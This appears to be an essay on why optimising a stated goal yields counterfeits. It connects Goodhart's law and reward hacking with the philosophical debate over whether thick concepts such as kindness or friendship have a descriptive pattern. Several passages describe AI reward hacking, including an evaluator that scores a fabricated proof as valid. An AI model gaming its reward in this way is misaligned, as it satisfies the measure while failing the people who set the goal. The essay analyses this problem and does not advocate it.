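# Why Stated Goals Get Counterfeited: Uncodifiable Concepts or Incomplete Specifications

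## Two explanations of why optimising a stated goal yields a counterfeit

People who want something good from an organisation, a market or a machine usually have to describe or measure it first. Work can then satisfy the description or measure without producing the good. Economists and AI researchers study this failure as a problem with targets and measurements. Moral philosophers have a related dispute about whether neutral terms could ever capture what words such as "kind" and "cruel" apply to. Together, these literatures offer two explanations of the failure. Either the description was incomplete, or the good has no pattern that neutral terms could describe, so no such description could have captured it.

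Suppose a company that runs a social app instructs a software system to produce friendship among its users. The system needs a definite goal, so the designers define friendship as frequent contact, self-disclosure and mutual help. The system pairs strangers, reminds them to write to each other, supplies questions that draw out confidences, and gives credits to anyone who does their partner a favour. After some months, the logs show pairs who meet every condition: they write daily, know each other's secrets and have lent each other money. Yet they are not friends, because each would stop writing on the day the credits stopped, and neither would be sorry.

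The designers' definition is a *proxy*, a measure or description that someone optimises in place of the thing wanted. *Proxy gaming* is raising the proxy without raising the thing wanted, or while lowering it. AI researchers call this reward hacking when a system trained on rewards does it. A *counterfeit* satisfies the proxy for a good without being an instance of that good, as the coached pairs do.

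### Goodhart's law

The example illustrates Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Its example is the AI benchmark, whose scores track a capability only until developers start tuning their models toward the scores.

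Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) present a simple model of this idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A regulator has a goal G, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. The regulator cannot act on G directly, so it allows only states in which a proxy M reaches a threshold c. The relation between M and G can then break down in four ways.

The mildest kind is regressional, where M equals G plus random noise. States with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have noise that raised M, so G is lower than M suggests. This happens with any inexact measure. Selecting for a high M still raises G on average, so noise alone would leave the company with somewhat disappointing friendships, not fake ones.

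Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy to values nobody had observed. Suppose the designers took their conditions from a survey of ordinary friends, who write to each other perhaps twice a week. The conditions may correlate well with friendship in that group. Among people who write forty times a day at a software prompt, the rough relation found in the survey may no longer be accurate, or a different relation may hold. Causal failure occurs when the regulator acts on the proxy itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades, which does not improve learning. The reminders and credits likewise produce contact without whatever ordinarily leads friends to seek each other out. Adversarial failure requires other agents with their own goals. The stock illustration, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people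 to breed cobras. Users who trade pointless favours to collect credits exploit a reward in the same way.

Goodhart's law is common ground between the two explanations, because it only requires G to be a function that assigns a value to each state. There doesn't have to be a formula for computing that value, and the states that score highly don't need to have anything else in common. People who think friendship has a full descriptive definition and people who think it has none both expect the coached pairs to turn out as they did.

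### Thick concepts, extension and supervenience

The disagreement starts with the concepts. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in 1985 for a concept, such as kind or cruel, that both describes a thing and evaluates it. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate while describing little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfishness as an example. Calling an act selfish means calling it bad in some way, but not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish agent must also give herself a certain priority over others. Friendship is a less standard example than kindness, but it can be treated as thick because calling a relationship a friendship ordinarily both describes how two people relate to each other and counts the relationship as worth having.

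Descriptive terms are those that a speaker can understand and apply without making an evaluation. The encyclopedia's examples include "square", "gold", "wombat" and, plausibly, "painful". "Painful" shows that a descriptive term need not refer to anything a bystander could see. A descriptive account of two people may include affection, boredom and the intention to stop writing next week, even if no log records them.

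A concept's *extension* is the set of all actual and possible things to which it correctly applies. The possible things matter here because a definition might fit every friendship in history and still be wrong, if some pair that has never existed would satisfy it without being friends. Ordinary users of the word may never encounter such a pair, but an optimiser that searches for whatever satisfies the definition may well create one.

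*Supervenience* is the principle that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some descriptive respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* traces this use of the word to R. M. Hare's work of 1952 and gives the example of an embezzling bank manager, whose act could not have been ethically different unless some other fact had also been different. Similarly, if two pairs of people are alike in their history, their feelings and everything they would do in any circumstances, then both pairs are friends or neither is. So the coached pairs must differ from real friends in some descriptive respect. That difference is easy to find in the example, since the coached pairs would stop writing.

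Supervenience guarantees some difference in each comparison between a friend and a non-friend, but not the same difference, or the same kind of difference, every time. The philosopher John McDowell pointed out this gap in 1981, in the argument that began the modern debate. The two explanations of counterfeits disagree about what fills that gap.

### Four reasons a specification can fail

The coached pairs show that the company's definition failed. They do not show why, and there is more than one candidate.

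The simplest explanation is that the designers left out a condition they could have stated. For example, they could have required that the contact would continue without the credits. The coached pairs would then no longer pass. Another counterfeit may appear and require another condition, but if omission is the whole problem, the list of conditions is finite.

Complexity is harder to fix than omission. How much contact a friendship needs may depend on distance, age, temperament and what the two friends have been through together, and the weight of each factor may depend on all the others. There would be a pattern, but nobody could write it down. For language models, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the difficulty in terms of contracts. A complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pairing of an input with an output, and there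 are too many possible outputs for anyone to go through. Omission and complexity are both forms of *underspecification*, which means that an objective leaves out part of a descriptive pattern that does exist.

Suppose next that the designers correctly specify the missing condition, that each person must care what happens to the other. The system still has data only on messages, logins and transfers, so it cannot optimise caring itself. It optimises some trace of caring, such as affectionate phrases, and the result is still a counterfeit. The fault now lies in measurement, a problem economists call non-contractibility. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) adopts their account, in which contracts leave out some actions and contingencies because nobody can observe them, or because no enforcer could verify them at a reasonable cost. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang,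 Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI case in which a flawed evaluator gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. This can happen even when everyone involved knows what a valid proof is.

Faulty measurement is easy to mistake for underspecification, because in both cases the optimiser's score ignores something that matters. But adding a clause to the goal fixes only underspecification, while faulty measurement requires a better instrument. Faulty measurement is just as easy to mistake for the absence of a pattern. If an investigator compares thousands of message logs and finds nothing common to all the real friendships, the friendships may still share something the logs don't record, such as a motive.

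Finally, there may be no descriptive pattern to leave out. *Shapelessness* is the claim that the things falling under an evaluative concept share no real descriptive similarity that unites them. Friends might be old colleagues who meet once a year, neighbours who quarrel every week but would each give the other a kidney, or chess players who have never exchanged a word about themselves. On this view, no search would find a descriptive feature that all friendships share and everything else lacks, because all that unites them is that they are friendships.

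Writers on AI seldom keep these reasons apart. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the developer's true goal "inexpressible in mathematical terms", which sounds like the strongest claim available, but their grounds are more modest. They argue that nobody could specify human preferences exhaustively, because preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit. Those are problems of omission and complexity. Maier, Maier and David add that people in different cultures interpret truthfulness differently, and that even one person's preferences seldom fit a coherent utility function. The last point is a separate objection, because it casts doubt on whether there is a single G at all. A person could accept all of this and still believe that friendship has a descriptive pattern.

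Wang and colleagues come closer to assuming the pattern exists. They write the true objective as a function of a rich set of features z, and the evaluator as a compressed version of those features that gives many different behaviours the same score. They attribute the compression to limited model capacity, checks that return only pass or fail, and restricted context windows, all of which are limits on the evaluator rather than the objective. But their examples of features are truthfulness, tone and safety, and at least safety is arguably evaluative already. A believer in shapelessness could accept the formula and deny only that anyone could rewrite z in purely descriptive terms.

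*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) comes closest to claiming shapelessness with the sentence "Evaluative judgments are not reducible to observable features." But the word "observable" makes this claim weaker than shapelessness. If friendship consists in what two people feel and intend, it may not reduce to observable features but still have a descriptive pattern.

### Why shapelessness and uncodifiability are different claims

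A concept is *uncodifiable* if no finite rule in descriptive terms picks out exactly the things it applies to. This is different from being shapeless, which means that nothing descriptive unites those things, although both seem to imply that definitions of friendship will not work.

Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, gives the fullest statement of the second claim. The "shape" of a concept, a phrase he takes from Debbie Roberts, is the real similarity between all and only the things that fall under it. Shapelessness is the thesis that evaluative concepts have no shape that one could grasp in independent descriptive terms. The similarity need not be part of the concept's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* compares water and H2O, which coincide even though neither concept contains the other and it took chemistry to find this out. Similarly, if psychologists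 discovered that all friendships, and nothing else, involve a particular arrangement of attachment and trust, friendship would have had a shape all along. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, states the thesis for moral concepts more briefly, saying that the actions to which such a concept correctly applies have no natural commonality.

Väyrynen notes that shapelessness is a claim about what is so in principle, so it does not follow if evaluative classifications merely correspond to patterns too complex for language or thought to capture. Friendships might form a single region in the space of descriptive facts, with a boundary that no rule could draw, just as an island is one piece of land even if its coastline is too irregular for any finite formula to trace exactly. Friendship would then have a shape despite being uncodifiable. It may even be codifiable, since a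 rule with a billion clauses is still finite, although no designer could write it and no user could follow it. The failure of human attempts to define friendship therefore does not establish that there is no rule.

Conversely, a concept can be shapeless, with nothing that unites its instances, and still be completely specified. Let a "blig" be anything that is a left shoe, a thunderstorm or a prime number. This rule is short and purely descriptive, and it picks out every blig, but bligs have nothing in common beyond fitting the rule. If friendship were forty unrelated kinds of relation, it would be shapeless too, but a designer with the list would have a perfect specification of it.

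This leaves a gap in the usual argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts distinguishes shapelessness from Descriptive Equivalence, the thesis that for every thick concept someone has, or could acquire, an independently intelligible description with the same extension. It then argues that shapelessness makes Descriptive Equivalence false, supposing that an outsider would extend the concept by noticing similarities between old cases and new ones. But someone with a complete list of the ways of being a friend would not need to notice similarities. Getting from shapelessness to uncodifiability therefore takes a further premise, which is plausible, that no finite list could cover all of those ways. The reverse inference fails too, because philosophers' poor record at defining thick terms, which the entry counts against Descriptive Equivalence, is also what we would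 expect if the concepts were merely complex.

Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether shapelessness is necessary for counterfeits. A theorem about proxies that omit features suggests that a system can produce a counterfeit of something whose descriptive pattern everybody knows. If so, the coached pairs are no evidence that friendship lacks a pattern. The second is whether shapelessness is sufficient. It concerns what friendships have in common, but the production of counterfeits also depends on what the system optimises and how hard, and a designer who relied on the verdicts of people who have friends would not be relying on a description of friendship. The third is whether anything observable would differ if shapelessness were true. The obvious check is the *outsider test*: whether someone who does not share or engage with an evaluative outlook could learn to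 apply its concepts correctly to new cases.

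## The case that evaluative concepts have no descriptive pattern

The outsider test comes from McDowell's 1981 article "Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following", which is about the nature of value, not targets or measurement. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that McDowell was arguing against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. As McDowell read them, both held that the world contains no values and that people project values onto it. On this view there is no cruelty to detect, so its defenders must explain what a competent speaker does when she calls an act cruel. The obvious explanation is that she detects some neutral feature of the act and has an attitude toward that feature which makes the act look bad to her.

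McDowell called separating these two parts disentangling, and he doubted that it is always possible. His doubt also applies to a designer who wants a neutral description of kindness, because the designer is looking for the same kind of feature that Hare and Mackie need.

### The argument about the outsider

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in two premises and a conclusion. Applied to chastity, they run roughly as follows:

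1. If the concept splits into an attitude and a description that fits all and only chaste things, then someone could learn what the concept applies to, including new cases, without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding its evaluative point.
3. Therefore the concept does not split in this way.

The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true. We can see why the first is attractive by imagining a visitor to a community that prizes chastity. The visitor has no grasp of the community's sexual morality. If everything the locals call chaste has some neutral feature, and nothing else has it, she can watch them, work out the feature and identify new cases without ever understanding why anyone cares about chastity.

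The second premise denies that the visitor could manage this. McDowell did not prove it, but asked his readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and expected them to find the visitor's success incredible. Williams, who took up the argument, thought that an anthropologist could count as an insider without sharing the community's values, but must at least grasp their point in imagination, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This low bar makes the premise easier to believe, because an outsider is now someone who cannot even imagine why chastity would matter. It also makes the premise hard to test on people, because an anthropologist who learned to predict the community's verdicts would almost certainly have grasped the point of the concept along the way, and a defender of the premise could then say that she was no longer an outsider.

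The outsider also can't directly observe a concept's extension, which is what the concept correctly applies to. They can observe only what the insiders apply it to, and the insiders may be mistaken. If the insiders wrongly call some people unchaste out of spite, an outsider who had found the true pattern would fail to predict their usage, since predicting it perfectly would mean copying their errors. Väyrynen deals with this by charitably assuming that the insiders have the extension right in the cases under discussion.

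McDowell then gave a reason why the outsider fails. Supervenience guarantees a descriptive difference between any two acts that get different verdicts, but it does not require the cruel acts to form a kind that anyone could recognise in descriptive terms. No matter how many of them someone describes and lists, McDowell wrote, "Understanding why just those things belong together may essentially require understanding the supervening term." He thought that inventing a neutral word for the group might not help, because people might be able to learn it only by first mastering the evaluative word.

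The argument's premises lead to the claim that the concept does not split. Shapelessness then explains why the outsider fails, since there is no pattern to find. Roberts's description of this as "one ready explanation" of the failure is fair, because the outsider would also fail if a pattern existed but was too intricate to notice.

### Cruelty, chocolate and tact

Defenders of shapelessness support it mainly with examples. In a 2000 passage that Väyrynen quotes, Margaret Little listed some very different cruel acts. One person kicks a dog, another teases somebody who is easily hurt, and the host of a party forgets to send an invitation. She contrasted them with a spinal tap, which inflicts pain without being cruel. She claimed that nobody can state what the cruel acts share and the spinal tap lacks without using the concept of cruelty.

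The obvious definitions of cruelty do fail. Causing pain is not enough, because the spinal tap causes pain and isn't cruel. Nor does cruelty require an intention to cause pain, since the host who forgot the invitation was cruel without one. Defining cruelty as causing pain for no compensating benefit would wrongly include a person who trips over a dog in the dark. Adding that the agent should have taken more care would cover the host and excuse the person who tripped, but "should" is an evaluative word. Replacing it would require setting out in neutral terms how much care each kind of relationship calls for.

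This sequence is suggestive, but it shows only that a few short definitions fail. Little's examples also differ most in outward behaviour, which is a poor place to look for what unites them. Roberts points out that animals may have nothing in common at the level of basic physics but still share the descriptive feature of being animals. Similarly, a kick and a missing invitation could share a pattern in what the agents felt, noticed or ignored. Cruelty is shapeless only if it lacks a pattern at every descriptive level, including the psychological one.

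In a 2010 example, Simon Kirchin keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the circumstances. It might be cruel for an adult to refuse to share chocolate with a young child who desperately wants some. If the adult refuses because the chocolate may rot the child's teeth, the refusal can be kind. But if somebody has also just hurt the child's feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. Kirchin thought that such variation could continue indefinitely, and that the concept of kindness might therefore "outrun" any description in non-ethical terms.

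Roberts finds the same variety in tact. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, yet it may be tactful if it stops them from making an embarrassing mistake. If a designer specified tact as politeness, the system would fail to interrupt even when interrupting would be tactful.

These examples are good evidence that short definitions of kindness, cruelty and tact will fail. But Väyrynen argues that many non-evaluative concepts resist definition in the same way, so the examples may not reveal anything peculiar to evaluative concepts.

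### Holism

Kirchin's case also illustrates *holism*, the view that a feature can count for a verdict in one case and against it in another. Refusing the chocolate counts towards cruelty when the child merely wants it, and towards kindness when her teeth are at risk. The standard example is enjoyment, which Garrett Cullity describes in the first part of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a symposium with Richard Holton. If I would enjoy doing something, that is normally a reason to do it, but if what I would enjoy is somebody's humiliation, the enjoyment counts against the act.

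Opponents of holism reply that the reason to go to the pub was non-sadistic enjoyment, rather than enjoyment as such, and that non-sadistic enjoyment always counts in favour. Cullity points out that excluding sadism is not enough, because some malice is not sadistic, some people enjoy the spectacle of harm without malice, and others enjoy destruction that harms nobody. The only succinct way to cover all the exceptions appears to be an evaluative term, such as "innocuous" or "morally permissible" enjoyment. Little's list had the same problem, with a definition that needed one exception after another until an evaluative word replaced them. But this point applies only to succinct definitions, and a long list of exceptions might still work.

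Cullity condenses an argument from shapelessness to holism whose usual sources are Jonathan Dancy, Little and McDowell. Descriptive concepts do not match evaluative ones, and Ludwig Wittgenstein showed that people can apply a concept consistently without any separately statable rule behind their practice. So there is no reason to expect principles that lead from descriptions to verdicts. If verdicts are independent of descriptions in this way, there is also no reason to expect each descriptive feature to contribute the same amount in the same direction wherever it occurs. Little concluded that every descriptive reason sometimes changes direction. Dancy went further, holding that even the cruelty of an act sometimes fails to count against it. Cullity defends the weaker view that some descriptive considerations change direction and others never do.

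The inference does not hold in reverse. Cullity separates the claim that some reasons change direction from the claim that no finite, exceptionless principle leads from descriptive conditions to a moral verdict, and he notes that philosophers have held each without the other. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny both that such principles exist and that reasons change direction. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith are willing to accept that reasons change direction but hold that such principles exist.

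Adding an odd number to a running total makes an even total odd and an odd total even. The same step has opposite effects in different contexts, and further steps can keep reversing the result forever, yet a single short rule determines whether the total is even at any point. The chocolate case shows that the effect of each fact depends on the others, but it would support shapelessness only if no comparable rule lay behind its reversals. The case by itself doesn't show whether there is one.

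### The weak and strong readings

The claim that cruelty has no descriptive pattern has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the meaning of "cruel" contains no description that fits all and only cruel acts. On the strong reading, cruel acts share no unifying descriptive pattern at all, not even one that people might discover. If cruelty is like water, whose chemical formula was never part of the word's meaning, only the weak reading is true.

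Väyrynen argues that the philosophical uses of shapelessness require the strong reading. Philosophers often use shapelessness to argue against non-cognitivists, who hold that evaluative words mainly express attitudes. But non-cognitivists need not claim that the meaning of "cruel" settles which acts are cruel. Simon Blackburn, a leading non-cognitivist, thought that a person with terrible moral standards could understand moral words as well as anyone else. Philosophers also use shapelessness against the view that goodness is some natural property, such as being pleasant. Defenders of that view can say that this identity is a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. The weak reading is therefore compatible with both positions.

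The weak reading is also compatible with descriptive specification. A designer needs a description with the right extension, whether or not it gives the meaning of the word. Someone who ordered H2O in a language with no word for water would still get water. If only the weak reading is true, consulting a dictionary or reflecting on what people mean by "kind" will not produce a definition, but psychological research might. Descriptive specification might fail in principle only if the strong reading is true.

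Even then, as the example of the bligs showed, the threat depends on ruling out a complete list. Roberts accepts that some descriptive features make each act tactful, but she denies that a long disjunction of all those features ("this, or this, or this") would be the property of tactfulness. A designer could agree with her about properties and still use the disjunction, provided it was finite.

Cullity's version of shapelessness closes this gap, because on his definition no finite disjunction of our descriptive concepts has the same extension as any evaluative concept. But this covers only the descriptive concepts we have. He adds in a footnote that it is hard to see how anyone could argue that there *could not* be descriptive concepts with the right extension, and he reads the argument for holism as relying only on our lacking them. That lack is a serious practical obstacle for a designer,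 but new concepts could remove it.

### What irreducibly thick concepts require

Many philosophers have instead concluded from the outsider's failure that thick concepts are irreducibly thick. On this view, nobody can analyse tact into a description plus a thin evaluation such as "good", because the two are fused. Roberts defines the position by asking which reductive analyses the outsider argument rules out, and finds that it rules out only one of those she considers.

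The argument succeeds against Hare's analysis. He held, in effect, that an act is tactful if it has a certain set of descriptive features and is good because it has them. He also held that anyone who judges one thing good for having those features must judge anything else with those features to be good. It follows that all and only tactful acts have these features, and an outsider could learn to spot them.

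A reductionist can escape by giving up Hare's second requirement. The features might make an act good in some contexts and not in others, with no finite set of principles specifying which. Blackburn's example is people who use "fat" as a sneer but exempt the singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him. An outsider might notice that everyone they sneer at is fat and still be unable to predict which fat people they will spare.

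Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) found another way to resist this argument, one that matters more for explaining counterfeits. On an analysis like theirs, calling an act tactful means saying that it is good and that it has features of a certain general type that make any act with them good. The type might be "having to do with concern for other people's feelings". The meaning of "tactful" doesn't specify which features of that type make an act good, so speakers have to settle this by evaluating. On this view a full descriptive pattern exists, but an outsider is very unlikely to find it without engaging with the evaluations.

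Elstein and Hurka's analysis therefore predicts the same failure as shapelessness does. If an outsider cannot learn to apply "tactful", the concept might have no descriptive pattern, or it might have one that is hard to find without evaluating. More failures by outsiders would not show which explanation is right, although a single clear success would count against shapelessness.

Roberts says that defenders of irreducible thickness need several commitments to set it apart from all such analyses. The concept must be shapeless, which excludes Elstein and Hurka's pattern. Its instances need not all share a descriptive feature, which separates the view from analyses on which everyone who attracts the sneer is at least fat. Calling an act tactful must be an evaluation in its own right, not a way of calling it good, because a reductionist could otherwise accept shapelessness and still analyse tact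 as goodness of a certain sort. Finally, case-by-case evaluation must determine which features make an act tactful, "in a way that cannot be specified in advance". Roberts intends this as a claim about both what makes acts tactful and how people find out which acts are.

Of these commitments, the independence of "tactful" from "good" doesn't matter to a designer, who wants to know whether a description could pick out the tactful acts. The others do matter, but they exclude less than one might expect. Roberts allows that there may be a rough descriptive account, such as that tact has something to do with other people's feelings. A shapeless concept could therefore have a fairly good proxy that failed only in unusual cases. Roberts also takes shapelessness to imply particularism, by which she means that there are no true and useful general principles about what acts must be like to be tactful.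 Väyrynen doubts this, because there could be many hedged principles, each holding that acts of a certain kind are tactful if all else is equal, even if the kinds have nothing descriptive in common.

On Roberts's view, an act's context can always change whether it is tactful, so two acts could match in all their own descriptive features while only one of them was tactful. She accepts this, and holds only a weaker form of supervenience, on which two *worlds* alike in every descriptive respect must be alike in value. If she is right, no description limited to the people involved and what passes between them would be enough for a designer. But a concept can depend on distant facts without being shapeless. Whether someone is the tallest person alive depends on everyone else on earth, yet the rule for deciding it is simple.

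### How much the argument establishes

McDowell argued only that supervenience leaves open the possibility that evaluative concepts are shapeless, though later writers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from his argument. He spent the rest of the article attacking what he saw as a prejudice against that possibility, the assumption that people apply a concept rationally only if they follow a rule that someone could grasp independently of their practice. Drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, he held that even someone who continues a series of numbers relies on inclinations she acquired when she learned the series, and that nobody could grasp the rule from outside all such inclinations. If people can do arithmetic rationally without a rule of that kind, they can also apply the concept of kindness rationally without one. This removes an objection to shapelessness but isn't evidence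 that evaluative concepts are shapeless.

In 2010, Kirchin concluded only that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know. Väyrynen, who had seen no one explicitly defend a stronger conclusion, replied that shapelessness is false for all he knows. Kirchin later judged the disentangling argument inconclusive, according to a review of his book *Thick Evaluation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

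More specifically, Väyrynen reports that Alexander Miller and Gerald Lang both accuse McDowell of conflating the weak and strong readings. If understanding "cruel" means knowing what the word means, then the outsider's failure shows at most that its meaning contains no adequate description, which is the weak reading. For the strong reading, McDowell needs the outsider to fail even if she may use anything that anyone could discover about cruel acts, as a chemist may use discoveries about water. Miller adds that the considerations about rules do not establish the strong reading either, because they show at most that reflection on our concepts will not reveal a descriptive pattern. Croom, who defends McDowell, thinks that critics have misunderstood those considerations.

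Roberts's interpretation of the article is the best reply to the charge of conflation. Hare and Mackie both thought that some neutral classification must correspond to each evaluative one, but only Hare made the neutral classification part of the evaluative word's meaning. McDowell meant to refute both. An argument only about meaning would have had no bearing on Mackie, so McDowell must have intended the strong reading from the start.

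This shows that McDowell wasn't confused about what he was trying to prove, but it doesn't strengthen his evidence. To answer Mackie, he needs the second premise to be that nobody could find an underlying pattern in cruelty the way chemists found one in water. Defenders can point out that the outsider's success seems incredible and that attempts at definition have long failed. But before anyone had analysed water, people could have cited the same kinds of evidence to argue that it has no hidden structure.

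Roberts agrees that there is no decisive argument for shapelessness, and adds that there is none against it either. She suggests two ways to strengthen the case for it. The first is a theory of properties on which a long disjunction of features does not count as a property. That would help a philosopher who wants to deny that tactfulness *is* the disjunction, but it would make no difference to a designer. The second is an account of how people can learn and rationally apply a concept whose instances share no descriptive feature. Such an account would have to answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith's objection, reported by Tsu, that concepts apply to things because of how those things are.

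## The case that a pattern exists, even if nobody can state it

Jackson, Pettit and Smith made this objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), arguing that moral concepts must have a descriptive pattern. In one of their examples, someone hears that a man broke a promise and concludes that he acted wrongly. Then she learns that he had to break it to save a life, and decides that he was right. When she finds out that many more people died because he broke it, she returns to her first verdict. A holist would use these reversals, as Kirchin used the chocolate, to show that no fact has a fixed effect. But they also show how closely moral judgements follow descriptive information, since a new descriptive fact was enough to change her mind each time.

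Jackson, Pettit and Smith treat it as a platitude that "predicates apply because of how things are", according to Tsu, who wrote his paper to answer them. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently to those acts and to no others. The three philosophers find that ordinary moral argument relies on the platitude, as when critics ask people who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, or people who reject contraception as unnatural why they accept spectacles.

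Tsu splits the platitude in two. The same word applies to descriptively similar things unless there is a good reason why not, and it does not apply to dissimilar things unless there is a good reason why it should. Shapelessness conflicts at most with the part about dissimilar things. But the arguments about abortion and contraception both reason from a similarity to the same verdict, so they support only the part about similar things. Supervenience doesn't support the part about dissimilar things either, because it is about things that are exactly alike. Tsu adds that similarity depends on how one measures it, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith supply no measure.

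Tsu also doubts that consistency shows much. A person could consistently apply "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that look green if examined up to today and things that look blue if examined later. His more realistic example is "jade", which covers two different minerals. This is a fair reply on behalf of shapelessness, but both words can be codified, because each has a short descriptive rule.

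### Learning from a limited stock of examples

The other argument starts from how people learn concepts, which is harder to explain without a pattern. A child who has seen enough examples of games can say whether an unfamiliar activity is a game or a borderline case. For Jackson, Pettit and Smith, being competent with a concept means being able to judge new cases in this way. Since a finite learner cannot have memorised everything the concept covers, they conclude that she must have picked up on something the new cases share with the old ones. They think the same is true of moral concepts.

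"Game" is an awkward example for Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because Wittgenstein used it to argue that the things a word covers may have only overlapping similarities, or "family resemblances". Tsu's schematic version has four games. The first and second share a feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3, but no single feature belongs to all four. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four have something in common, which is that each has F1 or F2 or F3, and they call this a *disjunctive commonality*.

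The list of features can be applied to new cases. If a fifth activity has F2, it is a game. The games therefore share more than the trivial property of belonging to the same collection, which the members of any collection share. A list of the four games would not settle whether a fifth activity is a game, so only a list of features could explain how a learner goes on to new cases. Tsu accepts that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have this kind of list in mind.

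A disjunctive commonality is much weaker than a shape, since even bligs have one. So if the learning argument works, it counts against uncodifiability but does not rule out shapelessness. Friendships might fall into many unrelated kinds, and people might learn them one by one.

The argument assumes that people are competent with moral concepts. Tsu mentions experimental work that might suggest people have only a motley set of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgements. If so, there would be little competence to explain. Defenders of shapelessness seldom make this objection, because they too believe that people apply moral concepts correctly.

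A more serious limit is that the new cases resemble the old ones. A child who learns the word "friend" at school later applies it correctly to neighbours and colleagues, who are much like the friends she has known. Her success is evidence of a pattern across that familiar range. What she learned may misclassify the unfamiliar pairs that an optimiser produces, or fail to classify them at all.

### Four accounts of how people could manage without a pattern

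Tsu collects four replies to the learning argument. Each gives some reason to doubt that competence requires a commonality, but a reply may merely move the pattern from the acts to the person who judges them.

Jay Garfield objects that if people acquire a concept by latching onto a commonality, that commonality has to be short and clear enough for a human mind to learn. Such a commonality ought to be easy to state, yet nobody has convincingly stated one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the commonality may be enormously complex and that people may be unable to articulate it, but Tsu thinks they then need to explain how anyone learns it.

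Those who think a pattern exists do owe an account of how people learn it, but people plainly learn things they cannot state. Most native speakers of English say "big red balloon" and not "red big balloon", but cannot give the rule. Many can recognise a friend's walk from across a street but could not describe what is distinctive about it. Nobody infers that the adjectives have no order or that the walk has no distinctive features. Trained neural networks may be another example. Garfield's reply also creates a difficulty for defenders of shapelessness. If a very complex pattern is too hard to learn from examples, it is not obvious why learning would be easier with no pattern at all. The reply exposes a gap in the account of learning, but gives no reason to think that the pattern is missing or that it lies in the judge.

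In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy says his opponents are wrong to infer that, because people learn moral concepts from instances, the instances must be similar in a way that only a believer in general principles can accept. He relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose research suggests another way to learn. According to Tsu, she held that the members of most concepts share no interesting commonality, not even a disjunctive one, and that people instead notice *prototypical* properties, which only the typical members have. Her subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. It is unclear why penguins should have taken longer if the subjects had been checking every animal for one feature common to all birds.

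Response times are evidence about how people sort birds, not about what birds have in common. The subjects did classify penguins as birds, and penguins share feathers and an ancestry with robins. So people can use a quick test for typical cases even when all the cases share a feature. Even a learner who has only a prototype needs some way to decide whether a new case is close enough to it. If closeness depends on descriptive features with fixed weights, then being close enough to the prototype is itself a descriptive rule, and there is still a descriptive pattern. But perhaps nobody can tell which resemblances to a typical kind act matter without seeing the point of kindness. In that case the pattern is in how the judge evaluates acts. Experiments with birds can't settle which is true of kindness.

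This kind of learner would also be easy to fool, because the coached pairs have most of the features that make a friendship look typical.

John Horty's reply uses the logic of *defaults*, generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can infer that Tweety flies, and will withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. On this account, competence with "bird" means knowing the defaults about birds and when they are defeated. Tsu argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith cannot accommodate this, because flying is not common to all birds. If they said that the commonality itself has exceptions, some birds would lack it, and they would have conceded shapelessness.

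Inferring what a bird is probably like, however, is different from deciding whether something is a bird, and people might use defaults for the first and a commonality for the second. Defaults can also help with deciding whether a moral concept applies, as the story of the broken promise shows. Breaking a promise is wrong by default, saving a life is an exception, and the further deaths are an exception to that exception. All three are stated in descriptive terms. If the full set of defaults and exceptions were finite and descriptive, it would amount to a complicated rule for the concept. If the exceptions never ran out, or if nobody could state them without a word like "innocuous", there would be no such rule. Horty's account is compatible with either possibility, so it does not by itself rule out a pattern.

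Tsu builds the last reply from McDowell's article. Perhaps the acts that a moral concept covers have nothing in common except that people respond to them in the same way, in which case Jackson, Pettit and Smith look for the unity in the wrong place. Using the concept competently would then require sharing what Wittgenstein called a form of life, which includes a shared sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what counts as a rebuke. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious.

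The foreigner has found a pattern in the dances, but the dances are only a small part of piety. If someone told him that the son hopes to make his parents laugh and forget their age, he might guess that telling them their favourite childhood stories would also be pious. He would have begun to grasp the point of the concept, as McDowell requires, but partly by learning a description that applies to new cases.

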